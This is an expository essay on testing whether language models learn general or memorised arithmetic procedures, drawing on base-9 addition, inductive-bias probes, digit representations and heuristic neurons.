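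A control for base 9 could keep the sums and the column layout but shuffle the results, so that 7 + 2 might give 4 with no carry. The shuffled table would contain as many facts as the real one, but no model could learn it from eight examples, because seeing every pair of digits in the units column at least once would take about 400 random sums on average. The comparison would therefore need a longer experiment, or a control rule that is as short as "carry at nine" but makes no sense as arithmetic, such as carrying whenever a column's upper digit is odd. If the model learnt this rule as fast as base 9, it would be a quick learner of new rules, and its speed in base 9 would not be evidence that it already knew how to add in other bases.

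Pretrained models can be surprisingly good at learning arbitrary rules. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) replaced the usual probe with a prompted language model, which got 74.48% of the random labels right, only 19.8 points below its score on the real ones. Measured by that gap, as is usual, it was the least selective probe tested, though other tests in the paper suggested the opposite. So a model doesn't have to fail on the random labels, and what matters is how much harder the arbitrary rule is to learn.

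The third control is a held-out variant from the ladder of tests, such as base 13. The variant must be rare in ordinary text, because the model may also have memorised common ones. Bases 8 and 16 would therefore be poor choices.

The table shows how one might interpret the results for a model that learns base 9 quickly.

| Untrained model | Arbitrary rule | Held-out variant | Most likely explanation |
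|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Slow | Succeeds | A general procedure, or parts that the model can combine for any base |
| Slow | Slow | Fails | A memorised base-9 procedure or a shortcut |
| Slow | Fast | Succeeds or fails | Quick learning of new rules in general |
| Fast | Fast or slow | Succeeds or fails | A design and training method that suit the task |

### What a model extrapolates from little data

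How quickly a model learns a task doesn't show what it has learnt. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of what a model has learnt, called the inductive-bias probe. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to fill in the gaps in its data one way rather than another. Every learner has one, because no finite set of examples determines the answers to all other questions. If a model has learnt how a domain works, it should fill in the gaps accordingly.

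One of their tests involves a line with five positions. A sequence of letters describes movements along it, with R for a step to the right and L for a step to the left. Starting from position 1, both R and RRL end at position 2. The researchers first train a model to predict the next movement in such sequences. They then give each position a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tune the model on 100 labelled sequences. A model that keeps track of the position should give R and RRL the same label, whatever that label is. They repeat this with 100 sets of random labels and calculate two scores:

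respecting state = P(same prediction | same position)

distinguishing state = 1 − P(same prediction | different positions).

Both scores are necessary because a model that always answers 0 respects the position perfectly but never distinguishes one position from another. The published scores are rescaled so that 0 means no information and 1 is perfect.

In their best-known test, they trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems, each a list of planet positions at regular intervals. It predicted the next positions in new systems with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. Its average squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming the planet stays put.

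According to Newton, a planet's motion depends on the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the transformer on 100 small data sets whose answers were simple functions of these quantities. It often gave similar answers for systems in very different states and different answers for systems in similar ones. They then fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on a planet, which by Newton's law is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance. Its predictions were poor. A program that searches for formulas found a different one to describe the predictions for each of five samples of solar systems, and three of the five, including cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), didn't involve distance.

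The examples did contain enough information. When a very simple method received the masses, positions and velocities directly and made each prediction from the two most similar training examples, the same program found Newton's law from its predictions in all five samples. However, the formulas don't prove that the transformer used five different laws. Fitting a formula to inaccurate predictions can produce a different result each time even if the model uses one crude method throughout.

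The planet model therefore predicted orbits very well without an inductive bias towards the laws behind them. Likewise, a model might add well in base 10 but, when fine-tuned on a few base-9 sums, extend them in a way that has little to do with carrying. Vafa and colleagues did not test arithmetic, but their method would be easy to adapt. The sums 27 + 62 and 26 + 63 have the same total in every base that has those digits. An experimenter could give every total a random label, fine-tune a model on 100 labelled sums, and check whether it gives these two the same label.

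Results for the board game Othello are another reason for caution about treating fast learning as evidence of general competence. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on 20 million games and compared it with an untrained one. The trained model was much better at learning to tell which player had more pieces on the board, with 95.6% accuracy against 75.4%. But it scored no better on the probe, with 0.703 against 0.708 for respecting the state of the board and 0.624 against 0.843 for distinguishing different boards. Its earlier training had helped it with a new task without giving it the expected bias towards the full board. It tended to treat two boards alike if they allowed the same moves, which was all it had needed to predict the next legal move. Across five types of model, those with a stronger bias towards the board generally did better on such new tasks, so the probe does measure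 something useful.

In a small test without fine-tuning, OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro were each given 450 positions of a planet and the force at 10 of them, and had to predict the force at the rest. The prompt didn't mention that the numbers were forces. The masses within one system never change, so the force times the squared distance is the same at every point, and the ten values were enough to reveal this. Most of the predictions were still poor, even though the models' training text contained a great deal of physics. A model may know a rule and yet fail to recognise from the examples that it applies.

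### Speed and the learning method

The planet result depends partly on how the researchers set up the training. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Kepler to Newton* that the original model received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate tokens. Neighbouring positions began as unrelated symbols, and after training the model's internal representations of them still matched the real coordinates only roughly. The model could hardly work out forces without a reliable measure of distance.

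Liu and colleagues gave a transformer the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise to its training data to make it more stable. The model fitted ellipses to the orbits, as Kepler had. When they also restricted the model to the most recent positions, it developed internal representations of forces, as Newton's theory would suggest. Newton's laws determine the next position from the last two, so the restriction made fitting a whole ellipse impractical. Both models could predict orbits, but the amount of past data available to them determined which procedure they learnt.

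The speed of recovery depends on the learning method as well as on what the model knows, which is a general objection to treating fast recovery as evidence of knowledge. In Voita and Titov's scheme, Alice and Bob must agree on the model, the training method and its random starting values. Donoway and colleagues note that a higher learning rate may lead to a better final model but require more bits early on. They consider this a real difference in how efficiently methods learn, and recommend using the same method for every model in a comparison.

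*Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) proves that the excess part of the code length sets an upper limit on the number of bits needed to describe the trained network, relative to the networks that the training method tends to produce from the same inputs. A short code may therefore mean that the method finds this solution easily, not that the solution is simple or was already in the model.

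Keeping the method fixed doesn't fully solve the problem, since pretrained and untrained models may need different learning rates. Trying several rates for each model and comparing each model's shortest code would be fairer. With demonstrations in the prompt, there is no separate training method to keep fixed, because the model's weights determine both what it knows and how it learns from the examples.

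Some researchers would say that we should be measuring the ability to learn quickly anyway. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills over a range of tasks, given its prior knowledge, its experience and how difficult the generalisation is. On this view, skill alone is poor evidence of intelligence, because enough built-in knowledge or practice can produce it without any ability to generalise. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's proposal, expresses doubt that the everyday notion of intelligence is just this kind of efficiency, but accepts that efficient learning is one sign of intelligence.

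The argument from fast recovery is that a model learnt quickly because it already had the procedure. Under Chollet's definition, the more of the procedure it already had, the less its speed shows about its ability to learn. A model that had memorised base 9 would recover fastest but deserve the least credit, because most of its skill would have come from its training text. Eight examples are also only a small part of a model's experience with numbers, which includes all the arithmetic in its training text. To measure learning ability, an experimenter would need a rule that is new to the model and an estimate of how much its earlier training had helped.

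## What persistent failure shows about memorised procedures

Suppose a model adds well in base 10 but still fails in base 9 after solved examples, a full statement of the rule and fine-tuning. To work in base 9, a general procedure for column addition needs only one new value, the total at which a column carries, and each remedy supplies it. A model with that procedure should therefore succeed. Since this one doesn't, its skill in base 10 must depend on something specific to base 10.

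Models rarely fail this completely. GPT-3.5 solved about a tenth of base-9 sums in 2023, but nearly all of them after Hu and colleagues fine-tuned it on base 9. That success is little evidence of how it had added in base 10, because enough training can build a second procedure. The failures that persist are narrower: GPT-4 still had a gap of 11 to 13 points in three bases after sixteen examples, and some fine-tuned models failed on numbers longer than those they were trained on. One has to rule out several other causes before attributing such failures to memorised procedures.

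### Competence and performance

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, define performance as how closely a system's behaviour meets a standard of success on a task, and competence as the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student may do well on an exam by cheating, or do badly because of nerves despite knowing the material. Millière and Rathkopf complain that researchers often discount a language model's good scores because it may lack competence, but seldom excuse its bad scores on the grounds that something else may have interfered.

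Wu and colleagues draw the same distinction for people. They suppose, without testing it, that people might also do worse in base 9 under time pressure but would succeed given time to reason and revise. They also concede that their models may not have had enough opportunity to work through the problems. Sixteen examples should have given GPT-4 more opportunity, but a sizeable gap remained.

*Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) warns against requiring near-perfect accuracy from models while ignoring people's mistakes. If a person got 88% of base-9 sums right after studying sixteen examples, we would probably say that they understood base 9 and that their errors were slips. GPT-4's errors might be slips too, but it got 99.9% right in base 10 under the same conditions, so something would have to make slips much more common in base 9.

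### Whether the altered task is harder

Base 9 may simply be harder. Wu and colleagues note that base 11 has an extra digit symbol, while sums in base 9 are longer on average. The difference in length is tiny, since 61% of two-digit sums have a three-digit answer in base 9 and 60% in base 10.

The choice of test sums matters more. Leaving out sums with the same answer in both bases removes every base-9 sum without a carry, whereas about a quarter of two-digit sums in base 10 have no carry. But this difference can't explain GPT-4's original gap, because if its base-10 test was a random sample, it solved at least 97% of the sums with a carry, against 38.6% in base 9.

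Without examples, GPT-4 did better in base 16 than in base 11, with 74.0% against 56.5%, even though base 16 has 256 pairs of digits and base 11 only 121. Difficulty still matters, because this advantage disappeared on four-digit sums, where GPT-4 scored 9.1% and 8.9%. In base 10 it still solved 83.4% of them. A reliable procedure that works only in base 10 is a more plausible explanation for this slower decline than memorised answers, which Wu and colleagues suggest could explain it because recalling an answer takes no more work for a long sum. There are 81 million four-digit sums, so GPT-4 can hardly have memorised most of the answers.

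Melodies pose a similar problem. A musician asked for a note in an unusual key may recall it in the familiar key and then transpose it. We can estimate how much this extra step would lower GPT-4's accuracy. GPT-4 named notes correctly 64.3% of the time in the familiar key, and in the comprehension check it found the right note of a new scale 94.3% of the time. If it had to do both, it should be right about 0.643 × 0.943 = 61% of the time, but it scored only 44.9% in the other keys. The estimate is rough because it relies on only 56 questions in the familiar key, but the extra step probably explains only a small part of the gap between the familiar key and the others. Wu and colleagues add that using this two-step method may itself be a sign that the model learnt the melodies in one key.

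A more direct test is to train networks that start with no default. *A Group Theoretic Analysis of the Symmetries Underlying Base Addition* (2025) trained small networks from scratch on three-digit sums in bases 3 to 5, with a separate network for each possible carry function (the rule for what one column passes to the next). The networks learnt some carry functions significantly better than others, so a changed rule can be harder in itself. If fresh networks learnt bases 9 and 11 as easily as base 10, the difficulty of the rule would be a poor explanation for the gap in pretrained models.

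### Too little room to work

A model may have the right procedure but too little computation to carry it out. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model that can repeat its internal processing before it answers. The model had to fill the gap in a sentence about someone making lamps from glow sticks in jars, who needed larger jars because "the ___ were too big". After a few repetitions it preferred "jars", and after more it preferred the correct answer, "glow sticks".

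The default and altered tasks may need different amounts of written reasoning. In *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings*, models that wrote little or no reasoning were excellent at ordinary addition but very poor at multiplication and division. Models that did well on the harder calculations wrote between 5,000 and 30,000 tokens for each one. If base-9 addition also needs more written reasoning than base-10 addition, giving both the same token limit puts base 9 at a disadvantage. An experimenter should raise the limit for both until neither score improves, then measure the gap.

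Repeated attempts provide another test. If each attempt solves a problem with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᴷ.

The smallest model tested by Liu and colleagues solved 8% of three-digit base-7 additions at the first attempt and 98% within 32 attempts, so it was not failing on the same 92% every time. If it had an independent 8% chance of solving each problem on every attempt, it would be expected to solve 93% within 32. Random guessing can't explain the result, because these sums have nearly 600 possible answers and 32 guesses would find the right one only about 5% of the time. Liu and colleagues also found that models with similar accuracy at the first attempt could differ greatly after many, so a single low score is poor evidence of persistent failure.

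### Side demands

A test may also require a skill that it isn't meant to measure. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, compared more and less demanding ways of testing the same ability. To test grammar, for example, a researcher can ask a model whether "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied" is better, or compare the probabilities it gives the two sentences, which doesn't require an explicit judgement. Across four kinds of task, including analogies, the more demanding methods produced lower scores. The difference was largest for models with fewer weights and less training data, so a small model's failure on an altered task is weaker evidence of a missing ability than a large model's failure.

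A required answer format can hide a model's competence. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that can't answer a question about someone's false belief in the required form, but shows the relevant competence in the probabilities it gives to different completions. For the base-9 sum 27 + 62, one could similarly compare the probabilities of 100, the correct answer, and 89, the base-10 answer. This would remove the format requirement, but the model would have to answer without written steps, which is also an obstacle. It would be better to let the model write its steps before comparing the probabilities.

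When human performance is the standard, people and models should be tested under similar conditions. Millière and Rathkopf describe a dispute about nested sentences such as "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are old", in which each verb has to agree with its own subject despite the nouns in between. Lakretz and colleagues had reported that people did better than language models on difficult sentences of this type. Lampinen (2023) pointed out that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received no preparation. With a few examples in the prompt, models matched or outperformed people, even on sentences with deeper nesting than those given to people.

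The original verdict was wrong because the researchers had not yet tried an easy remedy. GPT-4's remaining gap in base 9 is harder to attribute to an untried remedy, because sixteen solved sums make both the task and the answer format clear. The study of nested sentences still gives a good reason to test people under the same conditions before assuming they would do better in base 9.

Millière and Rathkopf think that counting could be a side demand of this kind in the dispute over shuffled alphabets. People also have to track how many letters to move, but this may hinder them less because they can look back at the printed alphabet. A model may struggle with a skill that people find trivial.

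Unfamiliar symbols may also be an obstacle. Bases 11 and 16 use letters as digits, and changing the symbols while staying in base 10 would test their effect separately. Reddy, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *1,729 vs. १७२९*, found that accuracy dropped substantially when they wrote numbers in scripts that are rare in training text. Solved examples and a list of the digits' values greatly narrowed the gap. *Semantic Deception* (2025) describes a stricter design, which presents the same five sums in different sets of invented symbols, with a dictionary in each prompt. If accuracy in base 10 with invented digits were as low as in base 11, the symbols would be the likely cause of the base 11 gap. They can't explain the gap in base 9, which uses only familiar digits.

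### Weak remedies and competing procedures

Persistent failure may also be due to the examples or training settings. For instance, a single example lowered GPT-4's accuracy in base 16. A better prompt, learning rate or set of training data might have worked.

A useful control is to apply the same method to something the model can certainly learn, as Yamin and colleagues did with a new answer format. If a training method fails on both base-9 arithmetic and an easy control task, the method is the more likely problem.

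A model may also contain both the general procedure and a memorised one that interferes with it. Millière and Rathkopf cite experiments by Nanda and colleagues on small transformers trained on modular addition, in which totals start again from zero when they reach a fixed value. The networks had already formed a general method while interference from memorised answers was still making them fail on new problems. Accuracy on new problems rose once further training had removed the memorised answers.

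The written digit of a column comes from this kind of addition, with the base as the fixed value, so something similar could happen in base 9. A low score alone doesn't show whether the model's base-9 procedure is suppressed or missing. To find out, an experimenter would have to disable the components that produce the decimal answer and see what the model writes instead. Correct base-9 answers would be evidence that the decimal procedure had been interfering, while random ones would suggest that the model had no other procedure.

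### Numbers stored as decimal digits

Even a model that knows the right steps may represent numbers in a form that suits only base 10. Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, tested this in Llama-3 and Mistral models with 8 and 7 billion weights. They trained probes to read each digit of a number up to 2,000 from the model's internal record. For base b, the probe had to place a digit t on a circle at

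(cos(2πt/b), sin(2πt/b)).

In base 10, the probes recovered every digit for 91% of unseen numbers in Llama-3 and 92% in Mistral. In most other bases, they did so for no more than about 20%. They did better in base 5, though still much worse than in base 10, perhaps because a number's last digit in base 5 depends only on its last decimal digit. Reading the whole number as a point on one large circle worked less than 1% of the time.

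The models' mistakes fit this explanation. When Llama-3 added seven numbers, most of its wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. A sum of 833 was more likely to come out as 823 than as 834, as if the model had got one digit wrong and the others right.

To test whether Llama-3 uses these circles, Levy and Geva rotated a digit by half a turn, which should change it by five, so that 375 becomes 325. The model gave exactly the intended number in 10 to 15% of cases, depending on the digit, and came close in about half. A random number would be correct 0.1% of the time. The circles therefore affect the answer, but the model may also store numbers in other ways. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) proposes a helix that combines a number's size with circles of periods 2, 5, 10 and 100.

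Decimal circles could make column sums harder in base 9, though they would not stop a model from reading the numbers, because 27 is written with the digits 2 and 7 in either base. On a circle with ten positions, each step is 36 degrees, so adding the angles for 7 and 2 gives 324 degrees, the position of 9. In base 9 each step should be 40 degrees, so that 7 + 2 completes the circle and returns to 0. A model that adds digits by adding angles would need another circle for base 9 or a way to correct the result afterwards.

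Unlike the other rival explanations, this one accepts that the skill is tied to base 10. It attributes this dependence to how the model stores numbers, and leaves open whether the steps themselves are general. One test would train base-9 probes before and after fine-tuning on base-9 sums, to see whether the model develops a circle of nine. Another would compare bases 4, 5 and 6 in a model with no special training. If the existing circles matter, base 5 should be easier than both its neighbours. GPT-4's success in base 8 suggests that a decimal representation need not remain an obstacle, although Levy and Geva did not examine that model.

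### Arithmetic by many small rules

Ruling out other causes makes memorised procedures the likely explanation, but finding such a procedure directly is better evidence. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) looked for one in Pythia, GPT-J and two Llama-3 models. The models had to answer problems such as 226 − 68 immediately, without examples or written steps.

Researchers replaced parts of the model's computation with values from other problems and found that a few attention heads bring the numbers together, after which feed-forward layers produce the answer. Only about 200 neurons in each of these layers, or 1.5%, were necessary for high accuracy. Many of them respond to a simple pattern. For example, one neuron in a later layer of the 8-billion-weight Llama-3 is active for subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and makes the numbers in that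 range more probable. Another might respond when the first number is even. Each neuron slightly favours many answers, and the right one, such as 158, becomes the most probable because several neurons favour it.

Nikankin and colleagues call this a bag of heuristics, and could assign 91% of the important neurons in the 8-billion-weight model to at least one type of heuristic. Disabling all the neurons of one type lowered accuracy by an average of 29 points, from 95%, on problems where that heuristic applied, and by less on other problems. When the model made mistakes, it usually had enough relevant heuristics, but their combined support for the right answer was too weak.

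They conclude that the models' method is somewhere between a robust algorithm and memorised answers. It clearly goes beyond memorised answers, since Levy and Geva report that Llama-3 gets about half of its sums of seven two-digit numbers right, and there are about 10¹⁴ such problems, far more than the training data could contain. A method can also be general without resembling a person's. Millière and Rathkopf argue that the relevant test is whether it works in new cases.

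Nikankin and colleagues tested only ordinary arithmetic, but we can work out which of these heuristics might still work in another base. The written answer to a two-digit sum in base 9 is at most 11 higher than the decimal answer for the same digits, so a neuron that promotes answers within a range of 30 numbers would often still include the right one. Heuristics about odd and even digits would be less reliable. In base 10, two numbers that end in even digits always have a sum that ends in an even digit, but in base 9, 14 + 16 = 31. The rule fails in every odd base when the units carry, but it holds in every even base, such as base 8, where 14 + 16 = 32.

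Some heuristics could work in any base if the model could change one number in them. *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) describes how models write the left-hand digits of a sum before working out the columns to the right, using only the next column to predict whether there will be a carry. For 147 + 291, 4 + 9 exceeds ten, so the model adds 1 to 1 + 2 and writes 4. For 147 + 253, the next column adds up to nine, so the carry depends on the units, which the heuristic doesn't use. In base 9, a column total of eight would cause the same difficulty. That total occurs for about 11% of digit pairs, against 10% for a total of nine in base 10, so the heuristic would work almost as well in base 9 if the model could adjust it.

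These results come from models that answered immediately. A reasoning model may use heuristics for each column and still follow a general procedure from one column to the next. Nikankin and colleagues also caution that a model that reads one digit at a time might use a different method from their models, which treat numbers of up to three digits as single tokens.

### Between memorised and general

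A procedure can depend on its usual conditions to a greater or lesser extent. The table shows what four types of learning would predict.

| What the model has learnt | New sums in base 10 | Base 8, with examples | Base 11, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual answers | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Heuristics for base 10 | Mostly right | Some right | Some right |
| Separate procedures for common bases | Right | Right | Some right |
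| One procedure with an adjustable base | Right | Right | Right |

Ordinary sums can't distinguish between the last two rows. In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) apply a puzzle by the philosopher Saul Kripke to this problem. Suppose someone has only added numbers below 57. Their answers fit addition, but they also fit "quus", an invented operation that gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and 5 otherwise. In the same way, decimal sums fit both "carry at ten" and "carry at the base". A model that has learnt to carry at ten has learnt a rule that works in decimal but doesn't extend to other bases.

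Barman and colleagues suggest looking at how accuracy falls as problems move away from the training data. If a model follows a rule but makes occasional slips, its accuracy should decline gradually. With an error rate of 1% per column, it would solve 90% of ten-column sums, 82% of twenty-column sums and 67% of forty-column sums. A sudden collapse just beyond the practised length would suggest that the model never learnt the rule, but a model may also collapse because it can't keep track of positions that weren't in its training data. In Hu and colleagues' base-9 test, fine-tuned Llama-2's accuracy on longer numbers dropped faster than a constant error rate would predict but didn't collapse at once.

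GPT-4's 2023 results fall between the last two rows of the table. After sixteen examples, it solved 99.9% of sums in base 8, which is common in computing, and 87 to 88% in the rarer bases 9 and 11. A model that could only add in base 10 would have scored zero in base 9, because the test left out every sum with the same answer in both bases. So GPT-4 must have applied much of what it knew to an unusual base, though less reliably than in a familiar one. Base 16 fits this pattern less well, because it is also common in computing but GPT-4 solved only 88.7% of sums in it.

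The gap between common and rare bases was clearer when GPT-4 was given no examples. Without step-by-step instructions, it solved 82.3% of sums in base 8 and 63.0% in base 16, but only 23.4% in base 9 and 38.4% in base 11. Wu and colleagues attribute this gap to how often the bases occur in text. But the two common bases are also even and the two rare ones odd, so decimal heuristics about odd and even digits would work in bases 8 and 16 but often fail in bases 9 and 11. Testing bases 6 and 14, which are even but rare, would help separate the two explanations. If GPT-4 did as badly there as in bases 9 and 11, familiarity would be the better explanation. If it did much better, some of its apparent knowledge of base 8 may have been decimal heuristics that also work in even bases.
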